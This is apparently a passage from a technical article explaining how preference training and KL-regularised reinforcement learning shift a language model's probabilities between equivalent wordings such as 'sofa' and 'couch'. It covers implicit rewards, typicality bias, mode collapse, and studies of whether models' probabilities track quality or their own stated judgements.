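The 60–40 lean towards "sofa" from the earlier sections results here from training that favoured "couch". Even odds don't indicate indifference either, because they appear only when the reward favoured the rarer word. Equal reward gives even odds only if the odds were even to begin with.

A very small difference in reward can turn odds of 3 to 1 into even odds. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))})$. If β is 0.1, the required difference of 1.1β is only 0.11, which corresponds to raters choosing "couch" about 53 per cent of the time.

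### The change in probability

The same formula can run backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends on the prompt but not on the answer, so it cancels out in any comparison of two answers to the same prompt. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* therefore needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the language model directly until the differences between implicit rewards fit the raters' choices.

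Suppose the probability of "sofa" falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and that of "couch" rises from 0.25 to 0.40. The implicit rewards are β ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22β for "sofa" and β ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47β for "couch". The reward for "couch" is higher by 0.69β, although "sofa" remains the more probable word.

The change in a word's probability is better evidence of what training favoured than the final probability, because dividing by the old probability removes the effect of the model's initial usage. A final probability of 0.60 could come from common usage and no reward, rare usage and a large reward, or anything in between. The change in the odds of "sofa" over "couch" is also more informative than the probability of either word alone, which depends on how much training favoured the other candidates too.

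The calculation has several practical limits. It needs the reference model, which companies often don't release. It also assumes that training reached the optimum, but training stops early, and the weights that control "sofa" also control thousands of other words. If raters reward British spelling, "sofa" may become more likely too, even though no rater compared it with "couch". The implicit reward can also rank paraphrases badly in tests, as the next section describes.

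The reference may change during training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called ProRL that periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained. Each round that reached its optimum would multiply the probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$. After ten such rounds, a reward difference of 0.1β would have the effect of a difference of β, but comparing the final model with its last reference would show only the effect of 0.1β. Outputs with equal rewards would keep their original odds relative to each other.

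Even a perfect calculation recovers only what the training process favoured, which could reflect the raters' taste, a flaw in the reward model or a rule the developers wrote. The tests of persistence and internal state in the previous section are more relevant to whether the trained network comes to hold the preference itself.

### When raters like familiar wording

The equal-reward result assumes that raters score equally good paraphrases equally. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters tend to favour the more familiar paraphrase, which they call typicality bias. The paper draws on psychological findings that people like things they have seen before and that they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process.

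They model the reward as the true usefulness of an answer plus a bonus for familiarity, using the base model's log-probability as the measure of familiarity:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The full version includes a noise term as well. Dividing the bonus by β and taking the exponential gives π_ref(*y*) to the power α/β, so the formula for the new probability becomes

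$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

When two answers are equally useful, training now raises their original odds to a power above one. If α equals β, the power is 2, and odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. If α is three times β, the power is 4, and the same odds become 81 to 1. Sampling at a lower temperature has a similar effect, but here the change is in the weights, so it remains even when an operator samples at temperature 1.

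To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses, each pair sharing a prompt and a correctness rating. They then computed each response's average log-probability per token under two large base models and estimated how far it accounted for the remaining differences in helpfulness. The estimate of α, which would be zero if there were no bias, was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5.

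The result is strong evidence that raters favoured more probable text among equally correct answers, but weaker evidence that they favoured it *because* it was familiar. Two correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and if the clearer one is also more probable, the estimate counts a preference for clarity as a preference for familiarity. The 0.57 also can't be put directly into the exponent, because the size of α/β depends on the scale of the reward, and because the measurement used an average per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

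If the account is right, collecting more ratings wouldn't help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that a perfectly estimated reward would reproduce the raters' bias perfectly. The account also fits a finding by Liu, reported in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and training on preferences then reduced it. After the preference training, the answers to a question all had the same meaning for between 40 and 79 per cent of the questions in a test called TruthfulQA. This is a loss of variety in meaning as well as wording, so raters' taste in phrasing may be only part of the cause.

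The alternatives remain in the network. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several responses and their probabilities, rather than one response, diversity in creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. In one comparison, this recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. A peaked distribution after an ordinary request therefore partly reflects the form of the request.

Typicality bias also makes implicit rewards harder to interpret. If "sofa" goes from 75 to 90 per cent, the change does show that training favoured "sofa". But the raters may have favoured it only because they had seen it more often, in which case the reward reflects how common the word already was.

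### When the penalty is weak or missing

A small β magnifies small differences in reward. Suppose the reward model scores "sofa" 0.02 higher than "couch", a difference no reader would notice. This multiplies the odds of "sofa" over "couch" by 1.2 at β = 0.1, and by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, at β = 0.001. Learned reward models seldom give two texts exactly the same score, so when the penalty is weak, the language model can give one word a probability near 1 because of a negligible difference in reward.

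GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that in common settings, such as a weak KL penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, the optimum of the training objective itself concentrates probability on few answers. The ratio formula shows how this can happen with equal rewards. Suppose two correct solutions are each 100 tokens long, and every token has probability 0.9 in the first and 0.8 in the second. The first solution is then (0.9/0.8)¹⁰⁰, or about 130,000, times as probable as the second. Equal reward preserves that ratio, so the second solution still hardly ever appears once training has removed the wrong answers. GX-Chen and colleagues propose rescaling the rewards so that every high-reward answer gets substantial probability. If "sofa" starts out three times as probable as "couch", adding β ln 3 to the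 reward for "couch" would make the two equally probable.

Some training methods drop the penalty, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The objective is then only the expected reward. If both words earn 1, the model scores 1 whether it splits its probability between them 75–25, 50–50 or 100–0, so the course of training, not the objective, determines the split.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive that course in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They treat each outcome as having its own logit and follow the steepest path to higher expected reward. The odds between outcomes *i* and *j* then change at the rate

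$$\frac{d}{dt} \ln \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where $a_i$ is the reward of outcome *i* minus the current average reward. Each outcome's advantage enters multiplied by its own probability. Two good outcomes with the same reward have the same positive advantage, so the likelier one gets the larger push and its lead grows.

Suppose "sofa" starts at 45 per cent, "couch" at 15 and a wrong word at 40, and each good word gets reward 1 while the wrong one gets 0. Both good words then have an advantage of 0.4, and the log-odds of "sofa" over "couch" initially grow at a rate of (0.45 − 0.15) × 0.4 = 0.12. According to the equation, the odds of "sofa" over "couch" reach about 5.7 to 1 when the wrong word has fallen to 10 per cent and about 16 to 1 when it has fallen to 1 per cent, even though both good words earn the same reward throughout.

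Sinha and colleagues call collapse onto a few outcomes inevitable, which is true of this idealised process if it runs for ever. But as the wrong word disappears, the advantages of the good words approach zero and the drift becomes very slow, so a real training run may stop with the odds at 6 to 1 or 16 to 1. Real networks also share weights between words and learn from random samples, which can push the odds either way. The result also applies only to training that maximises expected reward alone. With a full KL penalty, words with equal rewards keep their old odds at the optimum.

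Sinha and colleagues showed this effect in a toy grid world with several equally rewarding regions. An agent trained with GRPO, a common algorithm, put most of its probability on one region. They then divided each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it, which cancels the advantage of common outcomes. In two dimensions, the distance from the target distribution fell from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

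The correction also changes what the odds mean, by making probability proportional to reward at the point where training settles. Two wordings with equal reward would then have even odds, and odds of 3 to 1 would mean that one wording earned three times the reward of the other. A 75–25 split therefore means something different under each training objective, and a reader can't tell from the output alone which objective produced it.

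A penalty can also fail to preserve the odds between good answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses one that applies only to the total probability of good answers against bad ones, so it does nothing to keep "sofa" and "couch" at their old odds.

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested the ordinary penalty at six strengths on a model with half a billion parameters. On a planning task, the strongest setting, β = 0.3, gave a diversity score of 0.931, close to the initial model's 0.91, and at least one of eight attempts succeeded on 82.5 per cent of problems. On a mathematical task, that success rate was 20.7 per cent with the same setting and 81.6 per cent with a method that retrained the model on varied solutions it had already found. Developers who care mainly about correct answers therefore sometimes have good reason to weaken the penalty, which lets the model's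 probabilities move further from those of the initial model.

### Is there already a reward in the logits?

The rewards discussed so far come from outside the network. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that every model trained to predict text already contains a reward model. If they are right, even a base model's lean towards "sofa" expresses some kind of valuation.

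Their proof uses inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from behaviour and looks for a reward that the behaviour would maximise. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already connected the two fields in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they rewrote one such method as ordinary prediction training with an extra term. Li and colleagues take a version of that method which learns from a fixed set of texts. With a scaling constant set to 1, it looks for a function *Q* that gives each token *a* in each context *s* a score, and maximises the average over the text of

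$$Q(s,a) - \ln \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}$$

This expression is the logarithm of the softmax probability of the token that the writer used, with *Q* in place of the logits. Prediction training maximises the same quantity, so the logits it produces are a solution for *Q*. A standard formula then converts *Q* into a reward for each token, by subtracting the value of the position that the token leads to. When the token rewards are added up over a whole answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave

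$$R(y) = \ln \pi(y) + V$$

where *V* depends only on the prompt. The hidden reward for "sofa" therefore exceeds that for "couch" by ln 1.5 = 0.405, which is the logit gap from the first section under another name. Li and colleagues themselves observe that text which occurs often in the training data gets a higher reward.

The algebra is sound, but this quantity can be called a reward only under an assumption. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states that the training text must consist of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. More exactly, Li and colleagues assume that the writers were maximising some reward plus a bonus for randomness, so that the probability of a text rose exponentially with its reward. If people wrote that way, how often they used a wording would by definition measure its value. The proof doesn't test whether they do. Any set of non-zero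 probabilities is the softmax of some set of scores, so the same steps would also derive a reward from the throws of a loaded die, with the highest reward for the face that comes up most often.

Li and colleagues accept that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and that even complete knowledge of the writers' habits wouldn't identify the true one. Their guarantee covers only comparisons between two answers. *LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the recovered reward is unique. It keeps the same kind of assumption about the writers and chooses the smallest reward that fits. This selects one candidate but doesn't show that any writer had it in mind.

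Where the assumption holds, the values are those of the people who wrote the text. For a base model, those are millions of people with different aims, and the recovered reward may not match the values of any of them. If each writer insists on their own word, the proof yields a mild preference for "sofa" that nobody has. In the banana example, it would recover what people find worth mentioning.

The recovered reward also depends on the instructions in the prompt. Li and colleagues gave a model prompts for different subject areas and used this reward to judge pairs of answers. The reward ranked the preferred answer higher in 76.9 per cent of academic cases with an academic prompt, but in only 32.0 per cent of the same cases with a prompt for literature and art. This dependence on the prompt is useful in a judge that serves many users, but it makes it less likely that the network contains a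 single set of values.

The main test used RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is better. The hidden reward picked the better answer 70.2 per cent of the time on average, about the same as the best specially trained reward model in the comparison (70.1) and more often than the best untrained alternative (64.6). It did well in chat (84.7) and safety (91.2), but was closer to the 50 per cent expected from guessing in mathematics (56.7), in code (53.2) and on the hardest pairs (49.4). The test shows that log-probabilities can be used to judge answers reasonably well. It can't show that this ability comes from prediction training alone, because the model was an instruction-tuned assistant and post-training had already affected its probabilities.

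A second experiment did start from a base model specialised in mathematics. Training it on its own hidden reward raised its average score on five mathematics tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Li and colleagues describe their results as initial, and the gain could also be explained without latent values, because a reward for probable text would discourage nonsense. In the example they give, the original model drifted into nonsense partway through its answer.

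As a side effect, rewarding an answer by its log-probability also raises the model's earlier odds to a power, because it adds the same term to the objective as typicality bias does. Li and colleagues set the penalty weight at 0.01. With the scaling constant at 1, the power at the optimum would be 101, which would turn a 60–40 lean towards "sofa" into practical certainty. They warn that the method could amplify a model's existing biases.

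*Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) identifies a related problem in open-ended writing, where rewarding a model's own confidence favours trivial text. Its remedy uses two models, a generalist and a version trained on high-quality writing of the desired kind. As with the implicit reward, one model serves as a baseline for the other, so text is not rewarded merely for being common.

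## Whether models give better text higher probability

A base model's probabilities estimate what people are likely to write, and people write far more sensible text than nonsense, so better text could usually be more probable. Several studies have tested this by comparing the probabilities of texts with judgements of their quality. The results depend on the model used and on how much the texts differed.

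### Too probable to be good

Holtzman and colleagues (2020), Zhang and colleagues (2021) and others found that the quality of text rises with its probability under a model of human writing up to a point, and then falls. Meister and colleagues (2022) placed the turning point near the entropy of human text, which suggests that good text is about as unpredictable as what people normally write. Researchers had long assumed that more probable text would seem more human and therefore be better. *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (Tan, Valvoda and colleagues, 2024) recounts how this assumption failed at the extremes.

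A biased coin shows why the most probable outcome can be a strange one. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 100 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 70 heads and 30 tails. But there are so many sequences with roughly 70 heads that 100 real tosses almost always produce one of them. A text that repeats one sentence for ever is like the sequence of 100 heads, because each new token is easy to predict after a few repetitions.

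The curve has little bearing on near-equivalent paraphrases. If a model gives "sofa" and "couch" odds of 60 to 40, replacing "sofa" with "couch" adds only 0.58 bits of surprise to a paragraph that may already contain a few hundred.

### Reward against the earlier model's probability

Tan and colleagues wanted to know what happens to this relationship after post-training. They compared each text's reward with its probability under the earlier model, the one that existed before training on human preferences. They start from the formula for the optimum in the previous section. Taking logarithms gives

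$$\ln \pi(y) = \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \ln Z$$

Now draw many texts from the post-trained model and average each term. The average of ln π(*y*) settles near a fixed value, minus the model's entropy, much as the share of heads settles near 70 per cent. The chance of missing that value by more than a given margin shrinks at least as fast as one over the number of texts. Since ln *Z* is also fixed, what remains is

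$$\text{average } \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \frac{\text{average } r(y)}{\beta} \approx \text{constant}$$

If one large sample's average reward is β higher than another's, its average log-probability under the earlier model should be 1 lower.

To test this, Tan and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 that other researchers had post-trained for helpfulness, along with its earlier model and its reward model. They took 1,000 prompts and generated two replies to each under 25 decoding settings, which combined five temperatures from 0.5 to 1.5 with different rules for discarding unlikely tokens. They then resampled the replies from each setting into large collections. Across collections, average reward and average log-probability had a correlation of −0.93. Higher temperatures gave text that was less probable under the earlier model and earned more reward.

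Across individual replies, the relationship was positive, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Simpson's paradox occurs when a pattern reverses after the data are grouped. The table shows how this can arise, using four invented replies and a β of 0.25.

| Setting | Less probable reply | More probable reply | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | log-probability −60, reward 1 | log-probability −20, reward 5 | −40, reward 3 |
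| High temperature | log-probability −64, reward 2 | log-probability −24, reward 6 | −44, reward 4 |

The more probable reply in each row scores higher, but when the rows are compared with each other, the setting with the less probable text scores higher. The averages also satisfy the equation, since −40 + 3/0.25 and −44 + 4/0.25 both equal −28.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the trade-off than the proof is. In a very large sample from one fixed distribution, both averages settle at fixed values, so one cannot rise as the other falls. The averages varied in the experiment because the decoding settings changed, and each change produces a new distribution for which the constant may be different. The correlation of −0.93 is also effectively based on 25 settings, because collections resampled from the same setting have almost the same averages. Top-p sampling that kept 95 per cent of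 the probability earned less reward than sampling that kept 90 per cent, which seems to go against the trend because the 95 per cent setting discards fewer unlikely tokens.

"Quality" here means a reward model's score. A reply's log-probability falls as it gets longer, so if the reward model favoured long replies, length could account for part of the trade-off between quality and probability.

The result applies only to the earlier model's probabilities. For the post-trained model, the first equation adds *r*(*y*)/β to a text's log-probability, so if two texts were equally probable before post-training, the one with the higher reward is more probable afterward. A helpful reply can therefore be probable as an assistant's answer even if it is improbable as web text. Tan and colleagues' title refers to the earlier model and does not mean that assistants give their best answers low probability.

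### When training on one wording lowers another

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, tested how two kinds of reward model score different wordings of the same answer. They built both kinds from the same language models, with the same training comparisons and the same loss. One kind had a separate scoring head, a small added layer that turns the network's internal representation of a prompt and reply into a single number. The other used the implicit reward, which is calculated from how far training has raised or lowered a reply's probability.

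The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Razin and colleagues wrote four replies that agreed, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagreed, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward model on 80 prompts to score agreement above disagreement. Then they tested the models on paraphrases that used different words, such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". The table gives the share of pairs in which the agreeing reply scored higher.

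| Replies tested | Separate scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrases, training prompts | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrases, new prompts | 100% | 1.9% |

These are averages over four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score near 2 per cent means the implicit reward was almost always higher for the disagreeing paraphrase. Other learning rates and values of β gave similar results.

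This happens because the probabilities of all tokens must sum to 1. Suppose a model captioning a photograph of a cat on a sofa gives "sofa" 0.50, "couch" 0.25, "floor" 0.20 and "rug" 0.05. Training on a comparison in which "sofa" beat "floor" raises the logit of "sofa" by 1 and lowers that of "floor" by 1. After softmax, "sofa" has 0.78, "couch" 0.14, "floor" 0.04 and "rug" 0.03. "Couch" has lost over 40 per cent of its probability, although it is as good a description as "sofa". Its implicit reward is β ln(0.144/0.25), or about −0.55β.

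"Rug" is wrong, but it has lost the same fraction of its probability as "couch" and so has the same implicit reward. Razin and colleagues prove this more generally for replies one token long, when training adjusts only the layer that turns internal representations into logits. The implicit reward then can't distinguish between two tokens absent from training, and its accuracy on them stays at 50 per cent.

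The experiment's 2 per cent is far below that, and the equation for longer replies shows how this can happen. According to the equation, when training raises a token in one context, it tends to lower another token most if each is probable in the other's context. Interchangeable words fit this condition well, so "certainly" tends to fall when training raises "yes", and "nope" tends to rise when training lowers "no". Meanwhile, the network's internal representations of the two agreeing replies can stay close together, and a scoring head that works from those representations raises the scores of both.

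Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with ordinary chat data. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of replies from the UltraFeedback collection. For the test, they had GPT-4.1 reword or translate replies to new prompts. They checked 40 of the rewordings by hand and found that 39 kept the meaning.

| Test | Separate scoring head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
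| New chat replies | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same replies, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| The same replies in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| The same replies in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| Mathematics and code (average of three tests) | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The implicit reward still did better than guessing on paraphrased chat replies, so the near-total reversal occurred only in the artificial experiment. Accuracy fell by about the same amount for both kinds of model between the original and paraphrased replies, just under 7 percentage points. The 10.8-point gap between them on paraphrases was already present on the original replies. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to the same cause, because new chat replies also tend to express familiar content in different words. The implicit reward did better than the other kind of model in mathematics and code, so it isn't a worse measure of everything.

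Another possible explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward model has to learn to produce good answers as well as recognise them, which is harder. Razin and colleagues tested this with a puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. After training, the implicit reward ranked a correct route above an incorrect one in 99.3 per cent of new cases, yet the same model never generated a correct route. Training had made correct routes more probable than before, but still too improbable to appear, so a change in probability can track correctness almost perfectly while the probability itself stays near zero.

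The agree–disagree experiment used very small models and only four replies on each side, and the larger test used models of up to 8 billion parameters. Both measured a trained ratio between two models' probabilities. For one of the chat models, Razin and colleagues also trained a version that used raw log-probability, without the earlier model, and found a similar pattern. That version had still learned from comparisons, so its results don't show how paraphrasing affects the raw probabilities of an ordinary assistant. They do suggest that a fall in the probability of "couch" isn't reliable evidence that training disfavoured the word.

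### Asking the model which sentence is better

Researchers can also ask a model directly which of two sentences is better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compared answers to such questions with sentence probabilities in six older models, up to OpenAI's GPT-3.5. For example, one method checks whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" has the higher probability. The other shows the model both sentences, asks which is the better English sentence, and compares the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". The second method therefore measures the probability of an answer about the sentences rather than the probability of the sentences themselves.

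Comparing the probabilities a model gave two sentences was nearly always at least as good a way to identify the grammatical one as asking the model. The two methods agreed less as the questions became less like plain word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't show that a model hasn't learned the grammar.

Some disagreement between the methods is expected because asking about a text is a different task from continuing it, as Wagner and Abend's example of the keys to the cabinet showed. But when the choice is between "has" and "have", both methods should favour the same sentence.

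Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. They used 1,048 pairs of sentences, asked about them in eight ways, and reversed the order of the sentences where a question showed both. Sentence probabilities identified the grammatical sentence more often than the models' stated verdicts did in models below 70 billion parameters, but less often in models of 70 billion and above. Hu and Levy had generally found that probabilities did better in older models.

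Both methods were fairly accurate, but they agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Two accurate methods can score this low if they fail on different sentences. Song and colleagues also compared how far one sentence led the other under each method, using the 294 pairs on which models and methods disagreed most. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, so a large lead in probability was a poor guide to how strongly the model's verdict favoured the same sentence.

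### Whether a model can consult its own probabilities

A model's stated verdicts might still draw imperfectly on its own probabilities. If so, its verdicts should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. Comparing two models trained on different text would be misleading, because they differ in many other ways, so Song and colleagues included copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. The more alike two models were, the better one's verdicts predicted the other's probabilities. After accounting for that similarity, the researchers found no extra advantage when a model's verdicts predicted its own probabilities.

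Song and colleagues found the same when they asked models to choose between two words to continue a passage. Some of the passages were grammatical nonsense or random strings of words, and the two words offered for these were equally common. Neither word was a better continuation, so an answer that matched the model's own probabilities would have been good evidence that it had access to them. They found no such evidence, but they caution that this is a null result and that larger, closed models might behave differently.

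Other experiments have had more success, usually after special training. *Looking Inward* (2024) trained models to predict features of their own replies, such as the second character. They predicted these better than other models trained on the same facts. The advantage disappeared for some properties of longer replies, possibly because the network can't work through a long reply before answering. The models also had no advantage in predicting when a user's hint would sway them. Song and colleagues point out that the experiment didn't control for how similar the models were.

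*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to begin its replies to 500 questions with arbitrary words. When asked afterwards what the first word of its reply would be, the model tended to name the right one, even though it had not been trained to predict its own replies. The study restricted the model's answers to the 50 words used in training, which made the test easier than an open question.

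Accurate reports can also have more than one source. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to make choices according to randomly assigned priorities, then asked them to report those priorities. The models couldn't infer the priorities from common sense or from their earlier choices, which they had no access to. But training might have stored a fact about the priorities alongside the habit of acting on them, and the reports could have repeated that fact. A model's report that it slightly favours "sofa" might similarly repeat stored information about its style without drawing on the 0.6 probability.

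*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets a useful standard by requiring that a model with special access to its own state judge its sampling temperature more accurately than a different model that sees the same prompt and sentence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the overall evidence on such access mixed. For now, it makes sense to measure a model's odds on two words rather than ask for them, and to ask the model only to learn which word it judges better.

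### What models produce and what they endorse

The same mismatch appears when a model produces an answer in one conversation and checks it in another. *RankAlign* (2025) measures this as a correlation between two log-odds over many possible answers. For example, it compares the log-odds of the model answering "mammal" when asked what a poodle is with the log-odds of it answering yes when asked whether a poodle is a mammal. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) reports that even frontier models may give a high probability to responses they judge incorrect and a low probability to responses they judge correct.

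The second kind of mismatch is often harmless. "Dog" and "mammal" are both correct for a poodle, so a model that almost always writes "dog" should still judge "mammal" correct, even though only one answer can fill the space. Training that forced the two measures to correlate would therefore have to handle answers that are equally correct but differ in how common they are. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* warns that earlier methods for closing the gap risk suppressing correct responses.

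Its remedy is to also ask the model for an incorrect response, then subtract each response's probability score under that request from its score under the original request. The scores are logarithmic, so subtracting them is the same as dividing the probabilities. The table applies this to the cat photograph, using invented numbers.

| Word | Probability when asked for a correct caption | Probability when asked for a wrong one | Ratio |
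|---|---|---|---|
| "sofa" | 0.57 | 0.003 | 190 |
| "couch" | 0.38 | 0.002 | 190 |
| "floor" | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

"Sofa" is one and a half times as probable as "couch" whether the model is asked for a correct caption or a wrong one, so dividing one probability by the other removes the difference in usage and gives both words the same ratio. By Bayes' rule, this ratio is proportional to the odds that a caption is correct given that it uses the word. Unlike the implicit reward, which uses an earlier model as its baseline, this method uses the same model with a different request, so it doesn't need access to the earlier model. The method assumes that the model writes wrong captions in its usual vocabulary. If the model used "couch" more often in wrong captions, the division would lower the ratio for "couch" even though the word is no less correct than "sofa".

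Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. *UQ* (2025) found that models' ability to check candidate answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to produce them. The trend became noisier with more models added, and the better answerer was not always the better checker. OpenAI's o3 checked answers more accurately than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini was better at answering. The gap between checking and producing is a difference in ability, so it would remain even if every model gave its highest probability to the answer it judged best.

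### When "likelier" can stand for "judged better"

Probability is a fair guide to which of two texts is better when they differ in only one respect and writers usually get that difference right. "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" differ by one word, so length and topic don't affect the comparison, and writers rarely make this mistake. Probability is a less reliable guide to the quality of whole answers, as the 70 per cent average in Li and colleagues' test showed.

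Probability is a less reliable guide to quality when two texts are close in quality, because a difference in usage can then more easily outweigh the difference in quality. Suppose the log-odds between two texts are the sum of a quality difference and a usage difference, and the usage difference is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The better text is then the more probable one in nearly 100 per cent of pairs when the quality difference is 5, in 84 per cent when it is 1 and in 54 per cent when it is 0.1. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured the two parts separately for ordinary text.

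Near-equivalent paraphrases are the extreme case, because there is almost no quality difference to find. A perfect measure of quality would return a tie, while raw probability almost never does. Whatever lead remains has to come from something else, such as common usage, length, tokenisation or the side effects of training on a different wording. Razin and colleagues' scoring heads show that information about shared meaning can be present inside the network when its token probabilities fail to reflect it. (Whether the network also holds an internal evaluation of its options is a separate matter.)

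If a model's judgment of which paraphrase is better doesn't match how likely it is to write each one, that isn't a sign that the model is confused. A model could write "sofa" rather than "couch" in a caption 60 per cent of the time, yet split its answers evenly when shown the two captions in both orders and asked which is better. Similarly, many people who always say "sofa" would agree that "couch" is just as good.

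## When spread means ignorance and when it means many wordings

When a model is asked where a cat is, a split in probability between "sofa" and "couch" may reflect only a choice of wording, while a split between "sofa" and "floor" may well reflect uncertainty about the cat's location. Entropy computed over whole texts can be the same in both cases.

Suppose two models answer the question "What is the capital of France?" The first gives a probability of 0.40 to "Paris", 0.35 to "It's Paris" and 0.25 to "The capital of France is Paris". The second gives 0.40 to "Paris", 0.35 to "Lyon" and 0.25 to "Marseille". With natural logarithms, which measure entropy in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), both models have an entropy of

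$$-0.40 \ln 0.40 - 0.35 \ln 0.35 - 0.25 \ln 0.25 \approx 1.08$$

That is close to 1.10, the maximum for three outcomes. But the first model always gives the same answer. If its three phrasings count as one answer with a probability of 1, its semantic entropy is zero. The second model's semantic entropy is still 1.08.

Most real cases are mixtures, and the total divides exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{text}) = H(\text{meaning}) + \sum_c p(c)\, H(\text{text} \mid c)$$

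Here *c* runs over the meanings, and *p*(*c*) is the total probability of all texts with that meaning. The first part is the semantic entropy. The second is the average entropy among texts that mean the same thing, which measures the spread of wording alone.

| Answers and probabilities | Entropy over texts | Part due to meaning | Part due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three phrasings of "Paris" | 1.08 | 0 | 1.08 |
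| Three different cities | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0 |
| "Paris" 0.40, "It's Paris" 0.35, "Lyon" 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Neither part can be negative, so semantic entropy never exceeds the entropy over texts. If a model nearly always produces the same text, it must nearly always give the same answer, but it can also word the same answer in many different ways.

### Wordings that compete

Researchers ran into this problem when they gave language models multiple-choice tests. A common method was to compute the probability of each listed answer after the question and choose the most probable one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that this method can choose a wrong answer. In one question, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which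 is a good answer but isn't on the list. That can leave "whirlpool bath" with a lower probability than "puddle".

The same thing happens when a test uses an unusual name for the right answer. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". If the test replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A.", GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral lead-in, such as "the answer is:", so that answers aren't penalised for being rare in general. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, and at every size this score was the best or joint best on more than 60 per cent of the datasets. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 33.2 to 58.0 per cent. On another set, ARC Easy, it fell from 73.5 to 63.3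 per cent, perhaps because the right answers there tend to be stock phrases, so high probability helps identify them.

To check that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues flipped some questions. In the original version, they gave the model "The bar closed because" and scored the endings "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". In the flipped version, they put each reason first and scored the same ending, "the bar closed", so wordings couldn't compete. In the original version, "it was 3:30AM" had a log-probability of about −20 and "it was 3 AM" about −16, which makes the first about 55 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. In the flipped version, the ending had a log-probability of about −12 after either reason.

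The overall scores are less clear than the example. Flipping the questions raised the accuracy of raw probability in four of the eight models, left it unchanged in one and lowered it in three. For the largest model, it fell from 85.2 to 83.6 per cent, while the division method had reached 89.2 per cent on the original questions. Awkward phrasing in the flipped questions may have cancelled some of the benefit. Even so, the results don't show that competition was the main limit on accuracy.

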